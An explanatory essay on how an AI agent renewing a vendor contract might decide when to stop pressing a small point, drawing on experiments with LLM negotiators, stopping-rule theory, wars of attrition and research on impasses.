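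Participants barely noticed how well their agents had bargained. In one case, Opus sold the folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06. An agent can apparently gain a few dollars by bargaining well without seeming unfair, at least among colleagues trading small items. The harm from pressing may therefore depend more on how the agent asks, and how many times, than on how much money changes hands.

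### Agents that know the counterpart's limit

The company's agent doesn't know the vendor's reservation value. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing more about the other side always helps. They told agents running on ten models to maximise their own gain, and gave them either no information about the other side, a rough indication such as a ranking, or exact values.

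The clearest losses came in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, which they could not revise, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. When agents knew the exact values, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below what the item was worth to them. As a result, many pairs that could have traded at a profit did not trade. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings, and 64.1% when they knew the exact values. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, but Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two percentage points.

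In markets with wide profit margins, full information reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models, while in markets with narrow margins it increased trades for several. Under the one-round test, agents should do the opposite and risk less for a small extra gain when the surplus is large. The danger is smaller for the company's agent, though, because it can still accept 5% after a refusal, while a seller who asks too much in the auction has no second chance.

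When two agents took turns making offers on a single item, full information often had a different effect. Knowing the other side's limit helped agents find a price that side would barely accept. GPT-5.1 agents with up to four messages agreed 93% of the time, up from 70%, but they split the gains much less evenly. Grok 4.7 agents with six messages agreed 100% of the time, up from 80%, and the side that made the first offer took most of the gains. Sellers kept 98.7% of the gains when they opened and 17.4% when they didn't.

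Longer talks produced fairer splits for most models, because the responding agent had time to counter. But some agents used the deadline to press for more. With full information, GPT-5.1 agents made the last possible offer in 57% of six-message negotiations, leaving the other agent to accept or get nothing. In about three-quarters of those cases, they demanded more than they had in their previous offer.

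The researchers also had agents exchange goods that the two sides valued differently. They counted offers that raised the proposing agent's gain but reduced both the counterpart's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such offers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 per negotiation when it knew only the counterpart's ranking of the goods and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. Full information raised the second agent's gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5.

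The company does the same if it insists on paying in 45 days, which is worth $40 to it but costs the vendor $80. The vendor would give up something worth $60 to the company in order to keep 30 days, so insisting on 45 would leave the company $20 worse off than a trade. The agent can discover this only by asking what the payment date is worth to the vendor.

Yet full information helped other models in the same exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 72.1% of the possible gains to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%, because they found better trades. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. A company that learns the vendor's limit can't assume the information will make its agent either greedy or wiser, but it can test this by replaying a few old negotiations with and without the figure.

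### What carries over to a contract renewal

In nearly all these experiments, the two sides had no further dealings after the negotiation. A counterpart that resented an agent's tactics could only walk away. It couldn't retaliate later by answering a support request slowly or quoting a higher price. The results therefore probably overstate the value of hard bargaining between two sides that will meet again. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their contest covered only single encounters, and they expect warmth to matter differently, perhaps more, once agents can remember one another.

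The breakdown rates are misleading in the other direction. About a third of the final-round MIT negotiations failed, but those agents still had everything to settle. The company and its vendor have agreed on almost everything, and a late message about the price cap is unlikely to undo that agreement. None of the studies measured the effect of one further request on a nearly finished contract, so the 1% figure remains a guess.

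Jared Curhan, who helped run the contest, tells Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly it is treated. A vendor desperate for customers might put up with a fourth request for 3%. That makes talks less likely to break down this year, but the vendor can still leave once it finds other customers.

The human evidence applies only partly to AI agents. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adjusted their concessions to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side, which the language models mostly failed to do. A tactic that works for a person who senses when to ease off may therefore fail for an agent that doesn't. Models also change quickly, and GPT-4o-mini is two years old. Even models from the same company reacted in opposite ways to the information in Erdogan and colleagues' exchanges.

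A company with 300 similar suppliers could run its own trial. After suppliers refused a small clause, the agent would press a random half of them once more and give way to the rest. Results from the 150 it pressed would soon give a usable estimate of p, to within about six percentage points.

The harm would be much harder to detect. If 75% of suppliers normally renew, a trial of this size would reliably detect only a drop of about 14 percentage points or more. At $3,000 a renewal, a 14-point drop would cost $420 per supplier, more than twice what the price cap is worth. The $10 estimate assumes a drop of a third of a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 270,000 suppliers in each half. A short questionnaire for the suppliers' salespeople would be more sensitive, since 300 answers could reveal a shift in satisfaction of about a third of a standard deviation. The job-offer study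 gives some reason to think that such a shift would affect later dealings, though nobody has shown this for software vendors.

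## Choosing a rule for when to stop

The one-round test needs fresh estimates before every message, and an agent in the middle of arguing for 3% is in a poor position to make them. Models in debates grew more confident with every speech. A stopping rule avoids this problem by fixing in advance when the agent will stop pressing. The rule can limit the number of messages, or it can name the result the agent will accept, which takes more work to set.

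The price cap allows a comparison in dollars. Suppose the vendor answers each message with a new cap between 5% and 3%, with every value equally likely. Real vendors don't choose their offers at random, but this assumption makes the arithmetic possible. A percentage point is worth $90 to the company, so each round brings an offer worth between $0 and $180. Suppose also that a round costs $10, which is roughly right when the vendor is very unlikely to walk away.

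### A limit on rounds

A fixed limit, such as "send at most three messages about any clause", requires no estimates. A manager can check the log to see whether the agent obeyed it, and the rule limits the damage if the agent's judgement is poor.

But the rule doesn't depend on what the vendor offers. An agent that always accepts the third offer gets $90 on average and spends $30 to get it, for a net of $60. Accepting the first offer would net $80. If the vendor's earlier offers stay open, the agent can take the best of the three, which averages $135, or $105 after costs, and no other number of rounds nets more.

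Even then, an agent that receives an offer of $175 in the first round will spend another $20 trying to gain at most $5. Three messages are also too many for the $40 payment term and possibly too few for the liability clause. The company could set a different limit for each clause according to its value, but if it knows those values, it can use a better rule.

### A fixed aspiration level

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. A year later Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing".

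One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the two buyers may not turn up together. If the seller has to answer each offer before seeing the next, a single minimum price is enough to decide which offers to accept.

Suppose the company tells its agent to accept anything worth $100 or more, which means a cap of about 3.9% or lower. The agent will need 2.25 rounds on average and accept an offer averaging $140, for a net $117.50. That is $12.50 more than the best limit on rounds nets, because the agent stops when it has a good offer instead of when it reaches a round limit.

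An agent that waits for a satisfactory offer may never get one. If the vendor will never go below 4%, its offers stop at $90, and an agent waiting for $100 will keep asking. Limiting the number of rounds prevents this. With a limit of three, and earlier offers still open, the net result falls from $117.50 to about $110, which is a reasonable loss in exchange for certainty that the dispute will end.

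Simon also allowed for several goals that a person can't combine into one total, such as the pay and the climate of a new job. An outcome is satisfactory if it reaches a separate minimum level for each goal. Separate minimums are convenient for a contract with three open points, but they can block good trades. Suppose the company requires at least 40 days to pay and a cap of 4% or lower. The agent would have to refuse a package of 30 days and a 3% cap, which is worth $180, even though the minimum terms together are worth only about $117. For points the company can price, one minimum value for the whole package is better.

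### Lowering the level as time runs out

Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Negotiating programs often base the level on the time remaining instead. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues note in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* that negotiators normally make larger concessions as the deadline approaches, but that most proposed formulas for this are rules of thumb.

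If there is a definite last round, the agent can work backwards from it to calculate the lowest offer to accept in each round. Say it has three rounds, and any offer it refuses lapses. In the third round it has to accept whatever it is offered, which is worth $80 on average after the cost of the round, so in the second round it should refuse anything below $80. The same reasoning gives a minimum of $98 for the first round. Following these minimums nets about $107, compared with $60 for always waiting for the third offer.

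In *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag and Hindriks (2013) did the same calculation for rounds that cost nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with one more offer to come should accept 0.5 or better. That threshold rises to 0.625 with two offers to come, 0.861 with ten and 0.981 with a hundred. If messages were free and the vendor had ten more offers to make, the company's agent should refuse anything below $155.

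A falling level helps most when there are few rounds. With two rounds, the best fixed level averages 0.593 and the falling one 0.625. With a hundred rounds, the averages are 0.969 and 0.981, so the extra calculation adds very little.

The agent should lower its aspiration level when time is running out, when rounds become more expensive, or when the vendor turns out to be less generous than expected. Money already spent is not a reason to lower it. If there is no deadline and the vendor's offers follow the same pattern throughout, the agent faces the same choice in the tenth round as in the first, so the level should stay the same. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for a different kind of deal. Simon thought more persistent searchers would rely more on widening their options and less on lowering their aspirations. An agent that can't get 3.9% would do better to offer to give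 up the payment term in exchange than to ask a fourth time.

### The optimal threshold

With no deadline, one figure is best for every round. Suppose the agent has an offer worth x dollars. The next offer will be better with probability (180 − x)/180, and if it is better, it will be better by (180 − x)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected improvement from one more round. The agent should continue while this exceeds the cost of the round, c, so the threshold is the x that solves

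**(180 − x)² / 360 = c**

If each round costs $10, the threshold is $120, or a cap of about 3.7%. At $40 a round, the threshold is $60, and at $90 the agent should take any offer. The one-round test gave an estimate of $42 for the full cost of a message about the price cap, most of it from breakdown risk. At that cost, the threshold is $57, or a cap of about 4.4%.

The threshold is only as accurate as the figure for c, and an AI agent's own costs are nearly zero. An agent that counted only five cents of computing per round would hold out for $176 and take 42 rounds on average. If each round cost the company $10, the company would end up about $246 worse off despite winning nearly everything it asked for. At zero cost, the agent would never accept less than the full $180. The company therefore has to include the breakdown risk, the harm to the relationship and its own staff's time in c, because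 c is the only part of the formula that makes the agent stop.

The same reasoning covers offers from different sources. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside and a fee for opening it. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. Each box has a "reservation price" (different from a side's reservation value), which is the reward in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening that box and leaving it shut. The best strategy is to keep opening the box with the highest reservation price until the reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If each of the vendor's future offers is a box, they all have a reservation price of $120.

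Each box's reservation price depends only on what happens if the searcher opens that box and then stops. This is enough because the best reward in hand can only grow, so the expected improvement from opening another box can only shrink. That meets the condition for looking only one step ahead. Weitzman's proof also assumes that the searcher knows the odds for each box, that opening one box reveals nothing about another, and that there is no binding deadline.

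A negotiation can easily break these assumptions. For instance, a vendor's second refusal is evidence of how it will answer a third time. Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize", but Adam, in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning processes.

Breakdown risk is easier to include because Weitzman's equation has a factor that can represent the chance of an accident that ends the search and destroys the rewards. With a 1% chance of losing the whole $3,000 surplus along with the offer in hand, and $12 in other costs, the threshold is about $56. Treating the risk as a flat charge gives $57, so the simpler formula will do.

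### How much a wrong level costs

The company will rarely know the vendor's range or its own costs well enough to find the exact threshold. The table shows what happens at $10 a round if the company sets the threshold too high or too low.

| Accept offers worth at least | Average rounds | Average offer accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | $90 | $80 |
| $60 | 1.5 | $120 | $105 |
| $100 | 2.25 | $140 | $117.50 |
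| $120 | 3 | $150 | $120 |
| $150 | 6 | $165 | $105 |
| $160 | 9 | $170 | $80 |
| $170 | 18 | $175 | −$5 |

Setting the level at $100 instead of $120 costs the company only $2.50. Setting it $30 too high costs $15, while setting it $30 too low costs $5. An agent that insists on $160 does no better than one that accepts the first offer it gets. Raising the level adds at most a few dollars to the accepted offer, but the number of rounds grows without limit as the level approaches $180. A company that is unsure should therefore choose a lower level.

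Baarslag and Hindriks found the same asymmetry when their agent forecast its opponents' offers. One version of the forecast overestimated how far the opponents would concede, so the agent held out for too much. A more cautious version, which assumed that future offers could fall anywhere between zero and the estimated maximum, beat both the first version and the competition agents it was tested against.

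The small loss from a rough guess bears on an old dispute about what satisficing is. On one view, an aspiration level is just the optimal threshold for someone who must give something up to keep searching. Simon's own appendix partly supports this view, because it derives the house seller's best acceptance price for each day. That price equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and choosing well afterwards.

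But Simon thought real sellers don't calculate this price. A seller can use the price just by comparing it with today's offer, but calculating it takes almost complete information about the offers that will arrive on every later day. Instead, he thought, sellers start high, watch what comes in and adjust until they get an offer they accept, without working out any probabilities. Simon wrote that one could speak of "the optimal degree of persistence" if people knew the costs of searching, but that in general they don't.

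*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the odds are known, but can do very well when they aren't.

The two approaches can lead an agent to stop at different points. If the cost of a round doubles to $20, the optimal threshold drops immediately from $120 to $95, while an aspiration level based on experience doesn't change until offers fall short of it. A company with records from 300 suppliers can calculate a threshold for a clause that comes up in every renewal. For an unfamiliar clause, it doesn't know the odds, so it would do better to pick a modest figure and adjust it. If that figure is within $20 or so of the optimal threshold, the company loses very little by doing without the theory.

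### Which request to make first

Weitzman's rule also determines which proposal the agent should try first. In his example, a firm can research two ways of making a product. One is cheaper and quicker to develop and is certain to save at least 55. The other has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The firm should try the riskier method first, because it can stop if that succeeds and still turn to the safer one if it fails. The advantage of this order is small, with an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9.

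For a request that either succeeds or fails, the reservation price is the value of success minus the ratio of the cost to the chance of success. On the earlier figures, asking again for 3% (a 20% chance of $180 at a cost of $42) has a reservation price of −$30. Proposing 4% (a 40% chance of $90 at a cost of $22) has a reservation price of $35. The agent should therefore propose 4% and not ask again for 3%.

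If the rival's offer were nearly as good and renewing were worth only $300, the costs would fall to $15 and $8.50. The reservation prices would be $105 and $69, and the agent should ask for 3% first and fall back to 4% if the vendor refuses. This assumes that refusing 3% doesn't make the vendor less willing to grant 4%.

Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, found the same effect of a good alternative. In their example, Bo has time to propose only one restaurant to a friend. Sushi is Bo's favorite, with a value of 0.9, but there is only a 20% chance that the friend will agree to it. Fast food has a value of 0.3 and a 90% chance of being accepted. If Bo gets nothing when the friend refuses, fast food is the better proposal, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29 for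 fast food, because Bo loses less if the friend refuses.

Florijn and colleagues also give a fast method for choosing a whole sequence of proposals, which the agent makes in order from best to worst for itself. They note that stopping early is irrational if there is no penalty for making proposals. If a company used this method without adding a penalty for each message, its agent would use every round it was allowed.

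### Rules used in negotiating software

Programs were exchanging offers long before modern language models existed, and their designers had to specify exactly when to accept. In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) compared 102 versions of such rules, which they call acceptance conditions. They took three of the best programs from a 2010 competition and replaced their acceptance rules with each version in turn. The opponents were all seven programs from the competition, which could make offers but not accept them.

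Each version played 2,520 three-minute negotiations on four subjects, including laptops and bicycle parts. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with 0 for failing to agree.

| When the program accepts | Agreements | Score per agreement | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer is worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| The offer is worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| 95% of the time has passed | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
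| The offer is at least as good as the program's own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| As in the row above, or the offer matches the best recent one in the last 2% of the time | almost 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The program with a constant threshold of 0.9 reached a deal only about a third of the time, though on excellent terms. A threshold of 0.55 did best on average, but the best threshold varied by subject, from around 0.6 for bicycle parts to between 0.7 and 0.8 for groceries, so a company can't expect one figure to suit all its contracts.

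Comparing an offer with the agent's own next offer keeps the agent from rejecting terms at least as good as those it is about to propose. If the agent is about to propose 4% and the vendor offers 3.9%, the agent should say yes. But the rule depends on the agent's own demands coming down. An agent that plans to keep repeating 3% will refuse anything worse forever. Accepting offers slightly worse than the program's next one raised the overall score to as much as 0.737.

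The combined rule in the last row solves the problem by changing what it accepts near the deadline. Once 2% of the time is left, the program accepts any offer at least as good as the best one it received during the previous 2%. Those recent offers are a fair guide to what could still arrive. A version that waited for an offer as good as any in the entire negotiation reached agreement only 93% of the time and scored 0.737.

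These programs lost nothing by taking longer and got nothing if they failed to agree, so it made sense for them to wait until nearly the end and then secure a deal. But the company loses something with every message, and a refusal normally leaves it with the vendor's 5%. Baarslag and colleagues say that other rules are needed once delay reduces the value of a contract or a side has an alternative to the deal. For the price cap, a workable combination would be to accept any offer that matches the agent's next proposal or reaches the aspiration level, and to take the vendor's best offer after the third message, whatever it is.

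### When the vendor reacts

All these calculations treat offers as random. Baarslag and Hindriks give a good argument for doing so when several issues are open: a counterpart that doesn't know the agent's priorities will propose various packages that are equally good for itself, but whose value to the agent varies unpredictably. In a 2011 competition between negotiating programs, only a quarter of the moves gave the other side a better offer than the previous one.

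The argument doesn't work for the price cap alone. Any vendor knows that a customer prefers 3% to 4%, so a vendor that offers 4% does so deliberately, partly in response to what the agent did. Baarslag and Hindriks acknowledge that a real opponent's behaviour depends on whether the agent accepts and on what it proposes instead, but their experiments used opponents whose offers depended on neither. Florijn and colleagues similarly assume that the chance of the other side accepting each proposal is fixed before the talks begin.

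The error can be large. Suppose each refusal irritates the vendor enough to lower the top of its range by $30, so that the first offer is worth up to $180, the second up to $150 and the third up to $120. The agent should then accept a first offer of $75 or more, instead of $120, and lower its minimum after each refusal. This plan nets about $96. If the agent sticks to $120 and gives up after three rounds, it nets about $46, less than the $80 it would make by accepting any first offer.

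A vendor can also respond by improving its offer a little each time, and then the agent should wait longer than the formula suggests. But the vendor may be waiting for the agent to move, or may have learned from earlier renewals that the agent always settles after the third message.

To use any of these rules, the company needs to know what suppliers offer after a refusal, which can differ from what they offer in general. It can learn this from its records if they list each supplier's offers in order. The agent should accept sooner if second offers are usually worse than first offers. If they are usually better, it can refuse once, provided the records also show how many suppliers never made a second offer.

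## Why small points end in deadlock

A vendor that stays at 5% may expect the agent to give way, while the agent stays at 3% because it expects the vendor to. The stopping rules didn't account for this because they treated the vendor's offers as chance events. How long the two wait depends on how much each side loses with each round and on what each believes about the other.

### When both sides know everything

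The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on the number of rounds. The other player can accept each proposal or refuse it and make the next one. Both players lose something when agreement is delayed, and each knows exactly how much the other loses.

Suppose the agent and a salesperson at the vendor are dividing the $180 difference between a 5% cap and a 3% cap. In one version of the model, each round of delay shrinks the patient agent's eventual share by 1% and the impatient salesperson's by 10%. The agent then gets about $165 if it makes the first proposal and $163 if the salesperson does. They agree in the first round because whoever proposes can work out what the other would gain by refusing and offers exactly that much.

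In the other version, every round has a fixed cost. Suppose a round costs the salesperson $15, for a quarter of an hour at $60 an hour, and costs the agent $0.10. The agent takes the whole $180 if it proposes first and $179.90 if the salesperson does. A salesperson who refuses an offer pays $15 to reach a round in which they can keep at most $0.10, so they accept even an offer of $0.

Taken literally, this means an agent should demand the whole of every small point from a busy person and expect an immediate yes. That's hard to believe, because a salesperson who stops reading the messages no longer pays $15 a round, and the model doesn't allow for that. The result also depends on tiny differences. If both sides paid $15, almost any division would fit the theory, but if one of them paid a cent less, that side would take nearly everything. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*,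 object to Rubinstein's theory on similar grounds, because slight impatience determines the whole outcome. Laboratory experiments with people have given the model only limited support.

AI agents may fit Rubinstein's theory somewhat better. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, haggled over an item while knowing each other's limits. As the theory predicts, the seller's share of the gain stayed roughly constant as the item's cost varied, and the side that made the first offer did better. When an agent was told that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, its prices implied less patience. A vendor that writes "close quickly" into its own agent's prompt may therefore be giving away small points without knowing it.

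### A war of attrition over $180

If neither side will accept anything but its own figure, the dispute becomes a war of attrition, in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to quit loses. According to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining.

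Ordinary bargaining can become a war of attrition when another round costs little. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) models bargaining in which each player decides privately whether to pay a fixed cost to stay for another round. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither player could improve on by changing only their own. When the cost and the players' impatience are small enough, every equilibrium in which both players behave alike is a war of attrition.

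Suppose that people negotiate for both companies, that a round costs each side $15, and that winning the price cap is worth $180 to each. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, gives the solution. Let h be the chance that the vendor gives way in a given round. Staying costs the company $15 and wins $180 with probability h. If staying paid on average, the company would never quit, and if it lost money, the company would quit at once. A real contest therefore needs the two to balance:

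**h × $180 = $15, so h = 1/12**

The same holds for the company's chance of giving way. Since either side can end the contest, it ends at a rate of 1/6 per round and lasts six rounds on average. The two sides spend an average of $180 between them, which is the whole value of the point. Each side wins half the time, so on average it wins $90 and spends $90, and neither gains anything. About one contest in seven lasts more than twelve rounds and costs the two sides over $360 combined.

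Cheaper messages don't reduce the total the agents spend. If two agents contest the same point at $0.10 each per round, each has a 1 in 1,800 chance of giving way in any round. On average, the contest then lasts 900 rounds and they still spend $180 between them.

### Why the agent should quit first, and why it probably won't

The same reasoning gives a strange result when an agent that pays $0.10 a round faces a salesperson who pays $15. The salesperson will keep paying $15 only if the agent gives way fairly often, at a rate of 1/12 per round. The agent will consider quitting only if the salesperson almost never gives way, at a rate of 1/1,800. So the agent gives way first in 150 of 151 contests, even though waiting costs it almost nothing.

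Levin calls this kind of result "a bit odd", and Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) calls it "quirky". It arises because each side's rate of giving way has to balance the other side's costs instead of its own. In this equilibrium, staying is worth exactly as much to an agent as quitting on schedule. Expecting real agents to behave this way would be a mistake.

There are two simpler equilibria, in which either the salesperson or the agent quits at once because the other never will. Neither wastes any money, but the basic theory doesn't predict which will happen. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson show in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* that adding a particular "irrational" strategy for each player can determine the outcome, with the more impatient side conceding immediately.

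Levin considers a version where each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it will never quit. An AI agent could easily be stubborn if its instructions forbid it to accept more than 3%. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, an ordinary agent that gives way at a rate of 1/12 per round will have done so by about round 55, so an agent still arguing after that must be stubborn. The salesperson, who gives way at a rate of 1/1,800, would take about 8,300 rounds to become equally convincing. But both sides have to reach that point together, because a side that knows the other will never quit has no reason to stay. The salesperson can therefore catch up only by giving way at the start about 99% of the time.

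A 1% doubt therefore reverses the prediction. To be evenly matched with the agent, the salesperson would need about a 97% chance of being stubborn. That figure can be realistic, because plenty of salespeople have no power to change a standard clause. The agent can outwait a busy salesperson only if that person is able to say yes.

Myatt extended the argument to players who don't know how much the other values the prize. Both that paper and *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) find that the side that looks weaker quits almost immediately, even if it values the prize more. Small differences in apparent strength have large effects, and uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger.

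Myatt points out, though, that if the weaker side always quits at once, the theory no longer explains why small disputes drag on. One explanation is that the two sides look nearly equal, a case in which Myatt's calculations still allow for a fight. Two agents running on the same model with similar instructions are about as equal as bargainers can be. Another explanation is that each side thinks the other is weaker, much as both sides in Prasad and Nguyen's debates expected to win. The theory gives them little help in agreeing on who should yield. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that when both sides have private information, the game generally has a continuum of equilibria.

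### Paying more than the prize

A war of attrition between rational players uses up, on average, as much as the prize is worth. People can do worse, as in a parlour game the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Someone who has bid 95 cents and hears a bid of $1 will lose 95 cents by stopping. Bidding $1.05 reduces the loss to five cents if the rival then stops, so they bid, and the rival faces the same choice. The bidding can go well past a dollar even though each bid looked sensible.

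A dispute over the price cap has the same structure. After ten rounds at $15 each, the company has spent $150, and another $15 might still win $180. The one-round test correctly ignores the $150, but the result will keep supporting another round if the agent overestimates its chance of winning. If the vendor gives way one time in twelve but the agent believes it is one in five, each $15 round appears to return $36 on average. The company should therefore set a limit on its total spending before the contest begins, when it can still walk away without spending anything.

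### What the two sides don't know about each other

A deadlock doesn't need two stubborn bargainers. It can happen because neither knows what the point is worth to the other.

Suppose that allowing 45 days to pay would cost the vendor anything from $0 to $80, depending on how much cash it has, with every amount equally likely. The extra days are worth $40 to the company, so a deal makes sense half the time. The company doesn't know the vendor's cost, and the best it can do is offer a concession worth $20 in exchange. A larger offer would succeed more often but leave the company with less from each deal. The vendor accepts $20 only when its cost is below $20, a quarter of the time, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. The vendor could reveal its true cost, but a vendor with plenty of cash gets a better offer by pretending to be short of it.

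In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy, so the problem isn't just clumsy offers. The result applies when the two are unsure whether a trade would benefit them both. The company and the vendor both know that renewing the contract benefits them, but neither knows whether 45 days is worth more to the company than it costs the vendor. A small point can therefore be harder to settle efficiently than the renewal itself.

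In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia found an exception when the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or when a trade changes their wealth enough to affect what they want. Neither condition is likely to apply to a company arguing over $40.

Language models may also be less skilled at exploiting private information than the theory assumes. When Deng and colleagues hid each agent's limit from the other, about 92% of possible trades still went through, compared with at most around 74% in related theoretical models. But the uncertainty caused some pointless haggling. In one exchange, a seller with a minimum of $1,000 described an offer of $1,050 as acceptable but turned it down and asked for $1,200. The buyer could pay at most $1,100.

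### Positions that nobody can withdraw

A negotiator who commits to a limit to avoid a deadlock can also cause one. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to them. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit won't convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more, $16,000 really is the limit, and the seller has to take it or lose the sale. Sending an agent with fixed instructions has the same effect if nobody can reach the agent's principal.

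An AI agent with orders never to accept more than 3% resembles Schelling's messenger, but the messenger tactic works only if the other side can see the orders and believes that nobody will change them. The vendor sees only a message that 3% is final, which any agent could send, and the company can rewrite its agent's instructions in a minute. The hidden limit therefore keeps the agent from going above 3% but gives the company hardly any bargaining power.

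The tactic can also fail when both sides use it. Schelling describes two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives, so both are committed to positions that can't be reconciled. Agents that receive their instructions before the talks start could easily do the same.

Vincent Crawford turned this argument into a mathematical model in 1982. Dutta (2010) explains in *On the Limits of Disagreement* that the two bargainers decide simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment, without knowing whether it will hold. How much each side would lose by backing down is private. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that if a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. Both sides are tempted to attempt a commitment because they can probably abandon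 it without losing much.

If each side's commitment really binds one time in ten, independently of the other's, both bind one time in a hundred. This matches the 1% breakdown risk in the one-round test.

People who know each other well may avoid deadlock. In a newer model, from Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, familiar bargainers agree immediately. Familiar here means that they won't stick to a plan both would rather renegotiate. The company and its vendor might be familiar in this sense after a year of working together, but an agent with no record of that year might not be.

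### A reputation for stubbornness

An agent can pretend to be committed to a demand when it isn't. In Abreu and Gul's model, each player may be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Ordinary players begin by copying one of these types. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, because the first player to make a different offer reveals that they were pretending and ends up conceding.

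In this model, a player is stronger if others think it more likely to be stubborn, if its opponent is more impatient, and if its own demand is smaller. The last of these is useful to an agent deciding what to ask for. Suppose the agent demands a cap of 3.8%, which would give the company 60% of the $180, and the vendor demands 4.8%, which would give the vendor 90%. Both are equally impatient, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Under the formulas, the vendor concedes at once about 97% of the time. The vendor loses more from each day of delay because it would get $72 by conceding, while the company would get only $18.

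As the chance that a player is stubborn approaches zero, so does the delay. If players can imitate enough different stubborn types, their shares then depend on their patience, as in Rubinstein's model. In this theory, long deadlocks happen only when there is a realistic chance that one side will never move. Companies that deploy agents with absolute limits increase that chance for everybody, because a counterpart can't tell which agents have them.

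### Wanted, forced and unwanted impasses

In the survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, both sides wanted 17% of recent impasses, one side forced 39%, and neither side wanted the rest. Each type calls for a different response. When both sides want the impasse, somebody has to change the structure of the talks, for instance by adding issues. When one side has forced it, the other needs to persuade that side or repair the relationship. When neither side wants it, the cause is usually a mistaken view of the situation, which better information can correct.

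A company can easily force an impasse without meaning to. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators gave up money to punish counterparts who expressed anger, and others in which negotiators with little power reached more impasses when they acted dominantly. A company that threatens to leave over $180 runs this risk when the vendor knows how much better its offer is than the rival's. The evidence that conceding slowly causes impasses is weaker. *A deep dive into distributive concession making and the likelihood of impasses* describes earlier studies of high demands and small concessions as inconclusive.

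Unwanted impasses often involve different ideas of what is fair. In wage talks that Schweinsberg and colleagues describe, teachers' unions compared their pay with the highest-paid districts, while school boards compared it with lower-paid ones. Likewise, the agent may justify 3% by last year's inflation, while the vendor justifies 5% by the rise in engineers' wages. Both can be sincere, and repeating their comparisons won't bring them closer.

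The medium also affects how often negotiations deadlock. In one study in their review, 50% of email negotiations ended in impasse, against 30% of those held face to face. In another, delaying each counteroffer by 45 seconds raised the impasse rate from 14% to 46%. These experiments involved people, many of them strangers, so the figures may not carry over to agents. But agents negotiate mostly in writing, and a vendor whose agent answers instantly may read too much into the delay when a company takes two days to approve each reply.

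Instructions can have an even larger effect. When researchers ran nearly the same exercise twice, impasses fell from 29% to about 1% after they added a sentence telling participants that their goal was to reach an agreement. A principal could put such a sentence in an agent's prompt. The prompt should include the reservation value too, since Schweinsberg and colleagues also report that people sometimes accept deals worse than their alternatives.

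### Finding out what kind of deadlock it is

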